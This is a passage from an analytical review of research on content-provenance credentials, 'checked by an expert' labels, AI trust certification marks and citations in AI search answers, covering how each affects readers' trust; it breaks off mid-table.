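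Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. That should have made Horshack's pug fail validation, and it did when he forced a tool to check for revocation, but the available tools didn't check by default. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, found in a later test that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes the check optional to protect users' privacy, because the app has to contact an online service about the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues would make the check compulsory and let apps download lists of revoked certificates instead of contacting the service, which they consider better for privacy too.

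Young and colleagues doubt that a conventional offline camera can ever provide high-confidence provenance. They recommend a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the signing process out of the owner's reach. Since version 2.3, certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is, so an app could display records from weakly and strongly protected cameras differently.

Apple has built a separate system. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the image data at the sensor, before other software handles it, and then develops the picture on Apple's servers under Apple's signature. This might prevent a trick like Horshack's, but developers pointed out that someone could still photograph a screen. The record would accurately show that a sensor captured light at that time, even if the scene was AI-generated.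 Apple presents the feature as a way to prove that "something actually happened", according to MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026), but the signature supports only the smaller claim that light reached a sensor.

Some attacks don't require a camera. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) mentions adversaries who replace a file's manifest with one that contains altered assertions. An attacker may also try to make a real picture look fake, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone could open a genuine photograph of police violence in an AI editor, change a patch of sky and post the result with the editor's signed record. If a platform displays only that AI was involved, viewers may dismiss the whole scene. Young and colleagues suggest showing which parts of a picture were edited,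 so that viewers can see that AI changed only the sky.

### More detail, more trust in the outlet

Credentials can affect reliance only if people react to them. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in autumn 2024. Each person saw six news article previews, mostly on finance and economics. Three came from one of their country's more trusted outlets, such as BBC News, and three from one of its less trusted outlets, such as The Sun.

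The picture in each preview had no credential, a Content Credentials logo, a logo with details such as the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described edits and how the picture had been verified. After each set of three, people rated their trust in the outlet on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average change from the version without a credential, in scale points:

| Rating | Logo only | Source details | Full panel |
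|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet | +0.13 | +0.29 | +0.50 |
| Credibility of the pictures | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.77 |
| Transparency of the pictures | +0.37 | +1.51 | +2.01 |

The half-point effect of a panel under a few stock-market pictures is about 8% of the scale's range. It is also about half the difference in trust between the more and less trusted outlets, which was about 1.05 points. The logo alone made no difference to trust in the American outlets. Age, gender and political orientation did not measurably change the labels' effect.

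Less trusted outlets gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points per level of detail (p = 0.037), or roughly 0.16 points with the full panel. Trattner and colleagues see this as an opportunity for these outlets. The benefit to readers is less clear, because some of the 63% of Britons who distrusted The Sun before the study may have had good reasons unrelated to who took its pictures.

The experiment shows convincingly that detailed panels raise trust by half a point, at least for a few minutes. Trust rose by about the same amount when compared with the ratings participants gave the outlets at the start of the survey. The experiment doesn't show that the extra trust was warranted. Every picture was a real stock or news photograph, and none had a false caption, so the study could not reveal whether a panel would raise trust just as much in an outlet that was using a misleading picture. In the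 paper's ethics checklist, Trattner and colleagues write that they "envision no negative impact" because the labels increase transparency.

It is also unclear which parts of the panels people were responding to. The researchers filled in missing details themselves and used the same placeholder text to describe the edits to each picture. This was a practical way to keep the panels comparable, but it means that some of the trust rested on text that didn't come from a camera or newsroom, so a well-made fake panel would presumably have had the same effect.

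No group saw the same facts in an ordinary caption without the logo, so the gains may have come entirely from the extra information rather than the signed record. The full panel also included a statement about verification, which makes it partly a verification label. The logo-only version, which tests the badge most directly, had the smallest effect.

The order of the survey questions may have enlarged the effects. Before rating their trust in an outlet, people answered questions about whether it was clear who had made each picture, when, and whether anyone had edited it. The panels supplied these facts, and people who saw no panel had just noticed that they didn't know them. The panels were also large and already open. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that this prominence probably amplified the effects compared with the smaller labels that news organisations have preferred in early trials.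 On a site that shows only an icon until someone clicks, the average effect would probably be closer to 0.13 than to 0.50.

Trattner and colleagues conclude that credentials raise trust in outlets mainly by making their pictures seem more credible. When they controlled for credibility ratings, the direct effect on trust disappeared. However, people rated credibility and trust in the same part of the survey, and someone with a generally good impression would have rated both highly. Randomly assigning the labels therefore doesn't establish that the change in credibility came before the change in trust.

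### Doubting honest pictures

In an earlier study, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) included deceptive items, which Trattner and colleagues left out. Some items were honest, some deceived through heavy editing, and others were real but had a false caption. The researchers showed these items to 595 people in the US and UK in a mock Twitter-like feed. Participants rated how much they trusted each picture or video and how accurate they thought the accompanying claim was, then rated everything again when they saw the same feed with provenance information.

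Credentials helped most when a file's recorded history exposed the deception. When people could see that an image had been composited, meaning it combined parts of several pictures, they trusted it less and judged its claims more accurately. Ratings of images that weren't composited changed in both directions. This would make sense if readers use the record well when it shows whether an image is deceptive, and otherwise have to guess.

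Feng and colleagues also gave some items incomplete or invalid records. Participants rated these items lower than counterparts whose records had no such problem, and in some cases stopped believing honest media. The researchers concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with that of the content. A gap in a true picture's editing history reflects the software that handled it, but people took it as evidence against the claim.

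The study dates from 2023, when few people had seen a credential, and familiarity may have changed their reactions since. Participants also rated the same feed twice, with only provenance added the second time, which may have encouraged them to change their answers. But the confusion is probably hard to fix with better wording alone, because Feng and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs and terms they tried. Participants wanted quicker ways to judge credibility, but a record of edits cannot provide one without misleading them.

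Credentials raised trust in one study and often lowered it in the other, possibly because people judge content by the state of its record. A complete record would then raise their trust and a damaged one would lower it, whether or not the claim is true. Trattner and colleagues tested only complete records, and they now ask whether a credential should turn red when all its metadata is missing. Feng and colleagues' results suggest this would be risky, because people would take a red mark as a judgment of the picture, when the most likely reason for the missing metadata is an ordinary upload. Young and colleagues would show the public only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the rest.

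### How much trust a known origin deserves

A verified origin deserves some extra trust. Readers often doubt real photographs, as nearly half did in Adena and colleagues' British experiment, and a camera's record gives them a reason to trust those photographs. A signer also has a reputation to lose. Young and colleagues add that trust in the content should depend on how much the viewer trusts the signer, so a record that names a careful newspaper deserves more trust than one that names an unknown company.

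How much a credential should raise a reader's trust in a picture depends on how misleading pictures are made. In the feed where AI made 60% of the misleading event photographs and 2% of the honest ones, suppose that 30% of camera pictures, honest or misleading, reach viewers with a valid camera credential. About 29% of the honest pictures then carry one (0.98 × 30%), compared with 12% of the misleading ones (0.40 × 30%). The credential multiplies the odds that a picture is honest by 2.45, so a reader who thought it had a 50% chance of being honest should raise that to 71%.

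| Situation | Factor for the odds | A reader at 50% should move to |
|---|---|---|
| AI made 60% of the misleading pictures, and none of these have a credential | 2.45 | 71% |
| The same, but forgers get a camera to sign 5% of their AI pictures | 1.96 | 66% |
| AI made 10% of the misleading pictures, and none of these have a credential | 1.09 | 52% |

A change in deceivers' tactics matters more here than a few forged records. If credentials become common and deceivers respond by putting false captions on real photographs, readers will learn almost nothing from a valid record about whether to believe a post.

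The main objection to badges is that people won't limit the extra trust to a file's origin. A study by Trattner and colleagues supports this worry. They measured credibility by asking whether an outlet's pictures were fair, unbiased and accurate, and the full panel raised the score by 0.77 points. A photographer's name and a date have some bearing on accuracy but very little on bias. People also placed more trust in the outlet's information in general. A newsroom that opens its records to inspection may be more careful in other ways, but that inference is sensible only while careful newsrooms are much more likely than careless ones to use credentials, and both will soon be able to attach them to agency photographs easily.

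The same credential can help or mislead depending on how much of it people see. Imagine a signed photograph of a 2019 flood posted with a caption saying it was taken last night. The L1 icon only makes the post look more official, while the L2 summary, which viewers must click to open, gives the date and shows that the caption is wrong. Suppose 50% of viewers would believe the post without a credential, 53% would believe it if they saw only the icon, and 10% would believe it after opening the summary. The credential would then reduce belief overall only if more than about 7% of viewers opened the summary. Putting the date and place beside the icon would remove the need to click, but it would take up space that platforms have so far preferred to save.

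An experiment could test this by attaching valid credentials to real photographs, some with true captions and some with false ones. Some people would see only the icon, and others would also see the date and place. If the icon raised belief in true and false captions equally, it would have the same effect as the green tick that only made readers more accepting. If the date and place raised belief in the true captions and lowered it in the false ones, these details would improve discernment, and platforms would have a good reason to show them by default.

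## Labels saying that an expert has checked the output

Content Credentials can show who published a health leaflet and when, but not whether its advice is right. Someone who knows the subject has to read the leaflet to judge that. With a label such as "checked by a doctor", a publisher can separate the check, which removes errors, from the notice that tells readers about it. If a site reviews every AI answer without saying so, readers see fewer errors but have no new reason to trust the answers. Readers may also trust unreviewed answers more if the site adds the notice anyway, even though the answers are no better.

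### A strict review, a slack review and the same badge

Say a site's AI system gets 800 out of 1,000 health questions right. A doctor reviews all the answers and passes 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The site publishes only the answers that pass, each with a badge. It therefore publishes 760 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so a badged answer is right about 90% of the time.

The site then expands, and the doctor has less time for each answer. The doctor now passes 99% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. From the next 1,000 questions, the site publishes 792 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so a badged answer is right about 81% of the time, hardly better than the 80% for unreviewed answers. The badge's likelihood ratio has fallen from about 2.4 to 1.1, but readers can't see the change because the badge looks the same.

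How much this matters depends on what readers do when they see the badge. The table compares readers who still judge each answer for themselves, and catch half of the wrong ones, with readers who accept anything that carries a badge:

| Review | Wrong answers published | Accepted by readers who catch half | Accepted by readers who trust the badge completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no badge | 200 | 100 | – |
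| Strict | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Slack | 180 | 90 | 180 |

With a strict review, readers who trust the badge completely accept 80 errors, slightly fewer than the 100 they accept with no review and only their own judgement. With a slack review, they accept 180, nearly twice as many as if the site had never hired the doctor. The figure of 40 is probably too optimistic, because the errors a doctor misses are likely to be harder for a layperson to spot than the ones the doctor removes.

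In this example every published answer has a badge, so the badge can't help readers choose between the site's answers. All of the benefit comes from the doctor holding back 120 wrong answers, and readers would get it without a badge. The badge could help readers who noticed it if the site also published the rejected answers, unmarked. Under the strict review, only 40 of those 160 answers would be right. A better option is for the doctor to correct the errors found in review. If all the corrections are sound, 920 of the 1,000 published answers are right.

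The badge becomes less informative as the AI improves. If the AI were right 98% of the time, badged answers would be right 99.1% of the time after a strict review and 98.2% after a slack one. A reviewer who finds one error in fifty answers will also struggle more to stay alert than one who finds ten.

### A tutor's name on AI study materials

A first-year economics course at a UK university provided a field test of a verification label in 2024/25. The lecturer for the second half of the course used Google's NotebookLM, which generates text and audio from uploaded documents, to turn the slides and readings into weekly podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides with quizzes. A graduate teaching assistant, who also taught the students' tutorials, checked every item before release. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) report that the tutor checked whether definitions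 matched the slides, diagrams used the course's terms, examples suited the level, and the documents supported the quiz answers. Where something was vague or off the point, the tutor changed the prompt or regenerated the section. Students received the materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified".

The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. This let Dang and Nguyen compare the change in one half with the change in the other, a method called difference-in-differences. Each year had 85 students, and each half of the exam carried 50 marks:

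| Average mark out of 50 | First half of the course | Second half of the course |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 35.87 | 34.12 |
| 2024/25 | 34.26 | 34.85 (with the AI materials) |

Marks rose by 0.73 in the second half, which had the materials, and fell by 1.61 in the first half, which didn't. That gives a difference of 2.34 marks in favour of the materials, most of which comes from the decline in the first half. The difference is an effect of the materials only if the second half would have declined as much as the first without them. Dang and Nguyen couldn't test this because they had only one earlier year of marks.

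The average also depends on a few students. When Dang and Nguyen removed the three students with the lowest second-half marks in 2023/24, the difference fell to 1.88 marks and was no longer significant on the stricter of two calculations (p = 0.099). Without the lowest five, it was 1.56 (p = 0.166).

A second result is more robust. In the UK, 60% is the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, which many employers require. The number of students below that boundary fell from 20 to 9 in the second half of the course but rose from 6 to 16 in the first half. As shares of 85 students, the two changes differ by 24.7 percentage points. The difference stayed at about 20 points or more when Dang and Nguyen removed up to eight of the weakest students. But almost half of it comes from results getting worse in the first half of the course.

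Students may have produced that pattern without learning more. They sat both halves in a single exam, so they may have spent their revision time on the half that had podcasts and neglected the other. Dang and Nguyen expected such a shift to weaken the correlation between a student's two marks. It rose instead, from 0.28 to 0.48, but the change wasn't significant, and they accept that they can't rule this explanation out. They have a stronger case against another explanation, a change in the exam's difficulty. The 2024/25 paper was an unused resit paper that the same examiner had written alongside the previous year's, to the same specification.

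About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of students. Dang and Nguyen attribute this to what they call judgement burden, the expertise and effort people need to separate good AI output from bad before they can learn from it. Weak students have the least knowledge to check with, so they should gain most when a tutor does the checking. This is plausible, but weak students might gain most from any extra material they can pause and replay, and quizzes help people remember things whether or not an AI wrote them.

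The study can't isolate the label's effect, because no students received unchecked versions of the podcasts or the checked podcasts without the label. The 24.7 points could come from the extra material, the tutor's corrections, the label's effect on how students used the material, or some mixture. Dang and Nguyen propose giving checked and unchecked versions of the same material to different students to measure the effect of checking. They also propose an experiment that would hold the content constant and randomise only the label.

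### "I do trust my GTA"

After the exam, a research assistant who had no part in teaching or marking spoke to 36 of the students and took notes. Many had been wary at first because they had caught ChatGPT making mistakes or heard that it invents things. The label changed how they approached the material, mostly because of whose name was on it. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [graduate teaching assistant]." Another took the materials seriously after seeing the name of someone they had spoken to in tutorials.

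Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to engage with the material without ending their scrutiny of it. The notes support the first claim better than the second. One student had been listening for mistakes, then saw the label and relaxed. Another was glad to concentrate on understanding instead of fact-checking. Even the student who reported becoming "more critical, not less" had stopped asking whether the content was right and was asking about its depth instead. All three left the fact-checking to the tutor. That was sensible if the tutor was good at it, and better for learning than listening to a podcast for mistakes, but it also made them less likely to catch any error the tutor missed.

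Dang and Nguyen recognize this risk. They note that people miss more of an automated aid's errors as the aid seems more reliable, and that a label can stay in place after the checking behind it has become cursory, for example when the material grows faster than the time for reviewing it. The tutor in this course estimated that checking took about half an hour for each week's set, or two and a half hours in all. That was nearly the whole additional cost of the materials, since generating them was almost free. A department that wanted to save money could therefore cut only the checking, and students would still see the same label. Dang and Nguyen recommend a log of what the tutor checked, when, and what changed, so that a decline in checking would show up in the record before it affected students.

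They also doubt that the effect would carry over to an unknown or anonymous checker. The students had met this tutor and had some basis for judging how careful the tutor was, whereas someone who reads "checked by a doctor" on a health site has no comparable basis for judging the doctor.

### AI answers with a doctor's name on them

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) comes close to testing a verification label on right and wrong answers, although it studied attributing AI answers to a doctor, which is a stronger claim than saying that a doctor checked them. The researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated the AI answers for accuracy. The researchers then put together a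 set of 30 AI answers rated high, a set of 30 rated low, and a set of 30 answers written by the HealthTap doctors.

One experiment did not label the answers with their source. Its 96 participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the real doctors' answers. If we count the low-accuracy answers as wrong, which is a little harsh because the doctors rated some of them "maybe", the first two figures give a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −1.4. This means people could barely tell good AI answers from poor ones and accepted nearly all of them. They were also about as inclined to follow the poor advice as the good. GPT-3 is a very old model and its successors give far fewer bad answers, but laypeople probably find a fluent bad answer no easier to spot today. These results suggest that readers can't do a medical reviewer's first job,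 removing errors, for themselves.

In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each of 100 people at the start that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. They assigned these labels at random, so the labels were often false. For most questions the labels made little difference. But people rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more trustworthy when they thought a doctor had written them than when they thought an AI (p = 0.013) or a doctor with AI help (p = 0.01) had. For the low-accuracy answers, the label made no significant difference (p = 0.49).

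There is thin evidence that the doctor label may have improved discernment, since it raised trust in the right answers but not in the wrong ones. That would fit the idea that people read more attentively when they believe a doctor is speaking. But only about 33 people saw each label, and each rated ten answers, of which three or four were poor. A significant effect on the right answers and a non-significant effect on the wrong ones doesn't show that the two effects differ, and trustworthiness was one of several ratings that the researchers tested. An experiment with several hundred people and a direct test of the difference could settle the question.

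The label "a doctor assisted by AI" comes closest to describing an AI answer that a doctor has reviewed, but people trusted the good answers less with this label than with "a doctor". A clinic that discloses both the AI and the doctor's review may therefore gain less trust than one that dishonestly omits the AI.

Shekar and colleagues also had doctors rate AI and human answers. Six doctors who didn't know the source of each answer scored the two kinds about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness. Three other doctors, who knew the source, rated the AI answers lower on all three. The groups were tiny and contained different people, so the gap might come partly from who was in them. If knowing the source does make doctors stricter, a clinic's reviewers will stop more errors but also reject more correct answers, unless they respond to their suspicion by checking the facts.

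### Credit for a human in the loop

Other recent studies agree that people give more trust to content when they hear that a human took part. *Label Over Logic?*, an experiment on how source labels affect people's judgements of fallacious arguments, measured trust under five labels. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports these averages:

| Source shown | Average trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
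| Human | 3.69 | 3.52 to 3.86 |
| Human + AI | 3.39 | 3.21 to 3.56 |
| AI + human | 3.06 | 2.88 to 3.23 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.76 to 3.10 |
| None | 2.83 | 2.65 to 3.01 |

Word order seems to have mattered. Labels that put the human first raised trust by about 0.3 points more than labels that put the AI first. With the AI first, adding a human raised trust by only 0.13 points over AI alone, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. If readers treat the second-named human as an afterthought, a publisher may gain little more trust from "AI-generated, human-reviewed" than from "AI-generated". Similarly, in the headline experiments by Altay and Gilardi, the penalty for AI content disappeared when people heard that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it.

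Patients show the same preference. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed patients about summaries of clinical trials and found that trust was lowest when AI worked alone and highest when humans did. None of these ratings shows whether the more trusted texts were better.

Patients may not look closely at how a medical AI device was checked. In the survey experiment reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), trust and willingness to use a device rose most when patients learned that a clinician oversaw it, that a regulator had approved it, that it performed well or that it added something to existing care. Information about how the makers had validated the device and managed safety had less influence. The paper suggests that patients may understand such abstract matters poorly and fall back on rules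 of thumb.

This is a problem for verification labels, because the strict review differs from the slack one only in its procedure, which patients seem to weigh least. A clinic that writes "a doctor oversees this system" may get most of the available trust without saying how the doctor oversees it. Performance figures are a welcome exception, since they had a large effect and are relevant to whether the output is right.

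Approval by an expert can also change what people do next. Patients who discussed draft information labels for medical AI in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) saw regulatory approval and a clinician's recommendation as reasons for trust. Some said a label would prompt them to take questions to their own clinician. One thought it could help people decide whether they needed to consult a clinician at all, which would save everyone time and money. That is a benefit when the device works well, but a patient who skipped the appointment because of the liver answer would lose a chance for someone to notice that its ranges ignored their age and sex.

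### Certification marks for whole systems

A certification mark means an auditor has examined an AI system or the company that runs it, not any particular answer. Like a standing disclaimer, it can't help users tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, but it could help them choose between chatbots if the better ones have it.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation had developed for digital services in general. To get the label, a company applies for an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. If it passes, it may use the label for three years, with two audits in that time.

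The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each picked one everyday use of AI, such as planning a route, and one high-stakes use, such as a medical diagnosis or a hiring decision. They rated how much they would trust the AI on a scale from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated the same AI again, assuming it had the label. Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes cases and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the everyday ones. About 71% said they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI with the label.

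These gains probably overstate the effect of a logo on a real product. The label was the only new information participants received between the two ratings, so they could easily guess what the survey was about, and no comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing the label. The AI was also imaginary and had no error rate, so nobody can say whether 58 was closer to the right level of trust than 49.

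In 12 interviews that preceded the survey, participants pointed out that the label included no measure of how often the AI was right, and some said this could lead to "blind trust". The criteria do include reliability, but the example that Scharowski and colleagues give is about keeping the service running, so an AI that is always available but wrong a third of the time could satisfy it. Users who take "reliable" to mean "usually right" will infer something from the label that the auditors did not check. Eight of the 12 interviewees thought the definition of reliability matched what they had in mind, while only two thought so of "fair user interaction".

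Changing a label's wording may not help. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found that the choice between these two words made no significant difference to people's attitudes to AI in cars or their acceptance of it, though "trustworthy" made them more likely to think the AI cared about their wellbeing.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals had no general effect on trust in an AI system. They raised trust only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This fits the economics students, who trusted the podcasts because they trusted their tutor. It may also help explain the Swiss result, since Scharowski and colleagues told their participants about the label before they rated it. Of those participants, 49% wanted a government to award such labels, 37% a non-governmental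 organisation and 5% a company. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) were more divided, and some were content for companies to certify themselves. In *In seal we trust?*, participants wanted verification seals more than any other kind, although they understood them least.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) is the clearest demonstration of how readily people follow a label. A hundred people from Germany and Austria looked at invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most products carried a small traffic light that supposedly showed how well they met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, acceptance and the intention to use the products all rose from red to yellow to green, as did the price people were willing to pay. Participants who said they knew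 more about AI reacted more strongly to the labels.

Pfeuffer paired the colours with the products at random and set no thresholds for the colours, so a green light carried no information about the fridge beside it. The participants couldn't have known this and weren't foolish to believe the label. But the experiment shows only that people's trust rises or falls with the label's rating, which can't support the paper's suggestion that such labels help people calibrate their trust.

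### Who applies for a badge

Reviewers can miss errors, but a weak standard also affects who asks for the badge, which economists call adverse selection. Imagine 100 health sites, 80 of them careful and 20 careless. A company sells a "trusted health site" seal to anyone who pays a fee and fills in a form. Most careful sites already have a good name, so only 20 of the 80 buy the seal. Careless sites have more to gain from looking respectable, and 12 of the 20 buy it. Of the 32 sites with the seal, 62.5% are careful, compared with 88% of those without it, so a reader who prefers sites with the seal will do worse than one who avoids them.

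A real audit reverses this. If all 20 careful applicants pass and 10 of the 12 careless ones fail, 20 of the 22 sites with the seal (91%) are careful. Careless sites that expect to fail will also stop applying, which helps readers further.

In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that had a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, with sites that didn't, and found the certified ones more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe had relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. A similar problem arose in November 2022, when Twitter started selling the blue tick that had until then marked accounts whose identity it had confirmed. Within days, an impostor with a paid tick was posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announcing free insulin. Anyone could buy the tick for a few dollars, and it was most useful to impostors because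 users still associated it with a confirmed identity.

Manufacturers put the CE mark on products to declare that the products meet EU requirements. Scharowski and colleagues note that some products carry the mark without meeting the standards, and that this led to additional quality labels, which confused consumers further. Several of their interviewees worried about the same thing happening with AI, and one compared it to the 20 or so labels on organic food.

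Verification labels on AI output are particularly prone to adverse selection because checking the text costs much more than generating it. A site that prints "checked by a doctor" without paying a doctor to read its answers can publish far more than a site that does pay for the checks, and it looks the same to readers. If the two compete for the same readers, the careful site has to find another way to show the difference or accept lower profits. Naming the doctor helps, because people can ask a named doctor about an answer and the doctor has a professional reputation to lose.

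Readers might not notice even a genuine check of someone's credentials. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, showed people health headlines with other readers' opinions, an expert's verdict and, for some, an AI system's verdict. In one experiment the expert's qualifications were only self-declared, and in another the researchers said they had verified them. The AI's verdict, which was always right, improved people's judgements in both experiments. If verified experts had been much more persuasive, the AI might have had less influence beside them, but this evidence is indirect because the study was designed to measure the AI's effect.

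Another weakness of voluntary badges is that users can't tell whether a product without a certification label failed the audit or never had one, as Scharowski and colleagues point out. Pfeuffer's traffic-light label is meant to solve this by marking poor products red instead of leaving them unlabelled. But her participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, so if the scheme were voluntary, the maker of a red product could raise people's trust in it by leaving the label off. Buyers who knew the scheme was voluntary might learn to suspect a missing label, though the readers in earlier experiments drew only weak conclusions from missing AI labels and fact-checks. Pfeuffer wants the law to make the labels compulsory. That would require an agreed way to decide which products deserve a green light, and she thinks good enough objective criteria don't yet exist.

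## Citations and automatic checks inside AI answers

A citation in an AI answer is like a provenance badge that links to the evidence, so readers can check it more easily than a label such as "checked by a doctor", which doesn't show what the doctor did. The number or link after a sentence is a claim that a particular web page supports it, and anyone can open the page to see whether it does.

A cited page may not exist, may be about something else, may cover the subject without supporting the sentence, or may support the sentence and be wrong. For example, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. To someone who doesn't open the links, that answer looks as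 well sourced as any other.

### How often the cited page supports the answer

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that 11.0% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews had no proper support in the cited pages. They ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. About 7.0% of the claims appeared on none of those pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and for 1.4% the pages conflicted with each other. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so a typical one had at least one unsupported claim.

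Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. They found no mistakes among the 60 "unsupported" verdicts in that sample. But the software didn't read social media pages, and YouTube was the most cited site, so a claim supported only by a video would have counted as unsupported. About half of the searches were about sport, and only 74 of the overviews were about health.

The figure is much worse for health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test AI models. Their software found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human checkers, and after correcting for this they estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims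 with no citation.

Harder questions explain only part of the gap between 11% and 43%, since support fell only from 52% for the simplest health questions to 46% for the most complex. The difference in method probably matters more. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the citations attached to the statement. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation right after a claim supported only 30–46% of chatbots' claims, and that a substantial share of the rest had support on another page cited in the same answer. A reader who clicks the link beside a sentence will therefore find that it doesn't support the sentence more than 11% of the time.

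Citation accuracy also varies between products. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of systems that search the web and write long reports. The cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search.

A citation that a reader doesn't open should reassure them only if answers with citations are right more often than answers without. In Google's health overviews, they don't seem to be. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and overviews without any earned 40.4%, which is not a significant difference. Among overviews with citations, those with better-supported statements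 were no more accurate. One possible reason is that Google's model writes the answer from what it learned in training and then looks for pages that match, though the study can't confirm this. The mere presence of a citation is therefore no reason to trust one of these overviews more.

### Trust in real and invented references

People trust answers more when they see citations. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google AI Overviews on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw no references, and others saw references with links that the researchers had randomly made valid or invalid (for example, invented or broken). Participants rated each answer on qualities such as accuracy, bias and completeness, and said how willing they would be to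 share it.

References raised both trust and willingness to share, and their validity made no measurable difference. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. References significantly raised trust for only three of the nine questions: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how certain the model was of each passage. Some participants saw only the uncertain passages highlighted, in orange, while others also saw the certain passages highlighted in green. Trust fell in both groups, but less in the group that also saw green. Li and Aral conclude that showing certainty lowers trust whether the certainty is high or low, but their design can't establish that because nobody saw green alone, and the orange highlighting could account for the whole drop. The drop isn't necessarily bad,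 since people had good reason to doubt the orange passages if those passages were less reliable. However, participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell which parts they doubted.

Other participants saw what percentage of users had supposedly found the answer helpful. The researchers had picked the number at random, from 65–95% for some answers and 5–35% for others. People trusted the answers with high numbers more, just as they had followed Pfeuffer's traffic lights, which were also assigned at random.

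Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw random pages left over from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did.

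Li and Aral found no such difference between good and bad references, perhaps because their bad ones were harder to recognise. In the ChatGPT experiment, hovering over a citation showed its web address. Someone who asks about the moon can see at once that an address about car insurance is irrelevant, but an invented reference may look suitable.

Participants hovered over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%, and they trusted those answers less. They may have found something wrong, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment doesn't show which, because participants chose what to check. When they checked a random citation, their average trust rating for the answer was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Seeing the address may have cancelled the benefit of an irrelevant citation, but the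 same pattern would appear if people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

Neither experiment compared right answers with wrong ones, so they can't show how citations affect people's ability to tell the two apart. They do show that references can increase people's trust in an answer even when the references don't support it.

### When sources helped people reject wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a more encouraging result. In August 2024, they gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both or neither. The table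 shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI, with d′ and c calculated from those percentages:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
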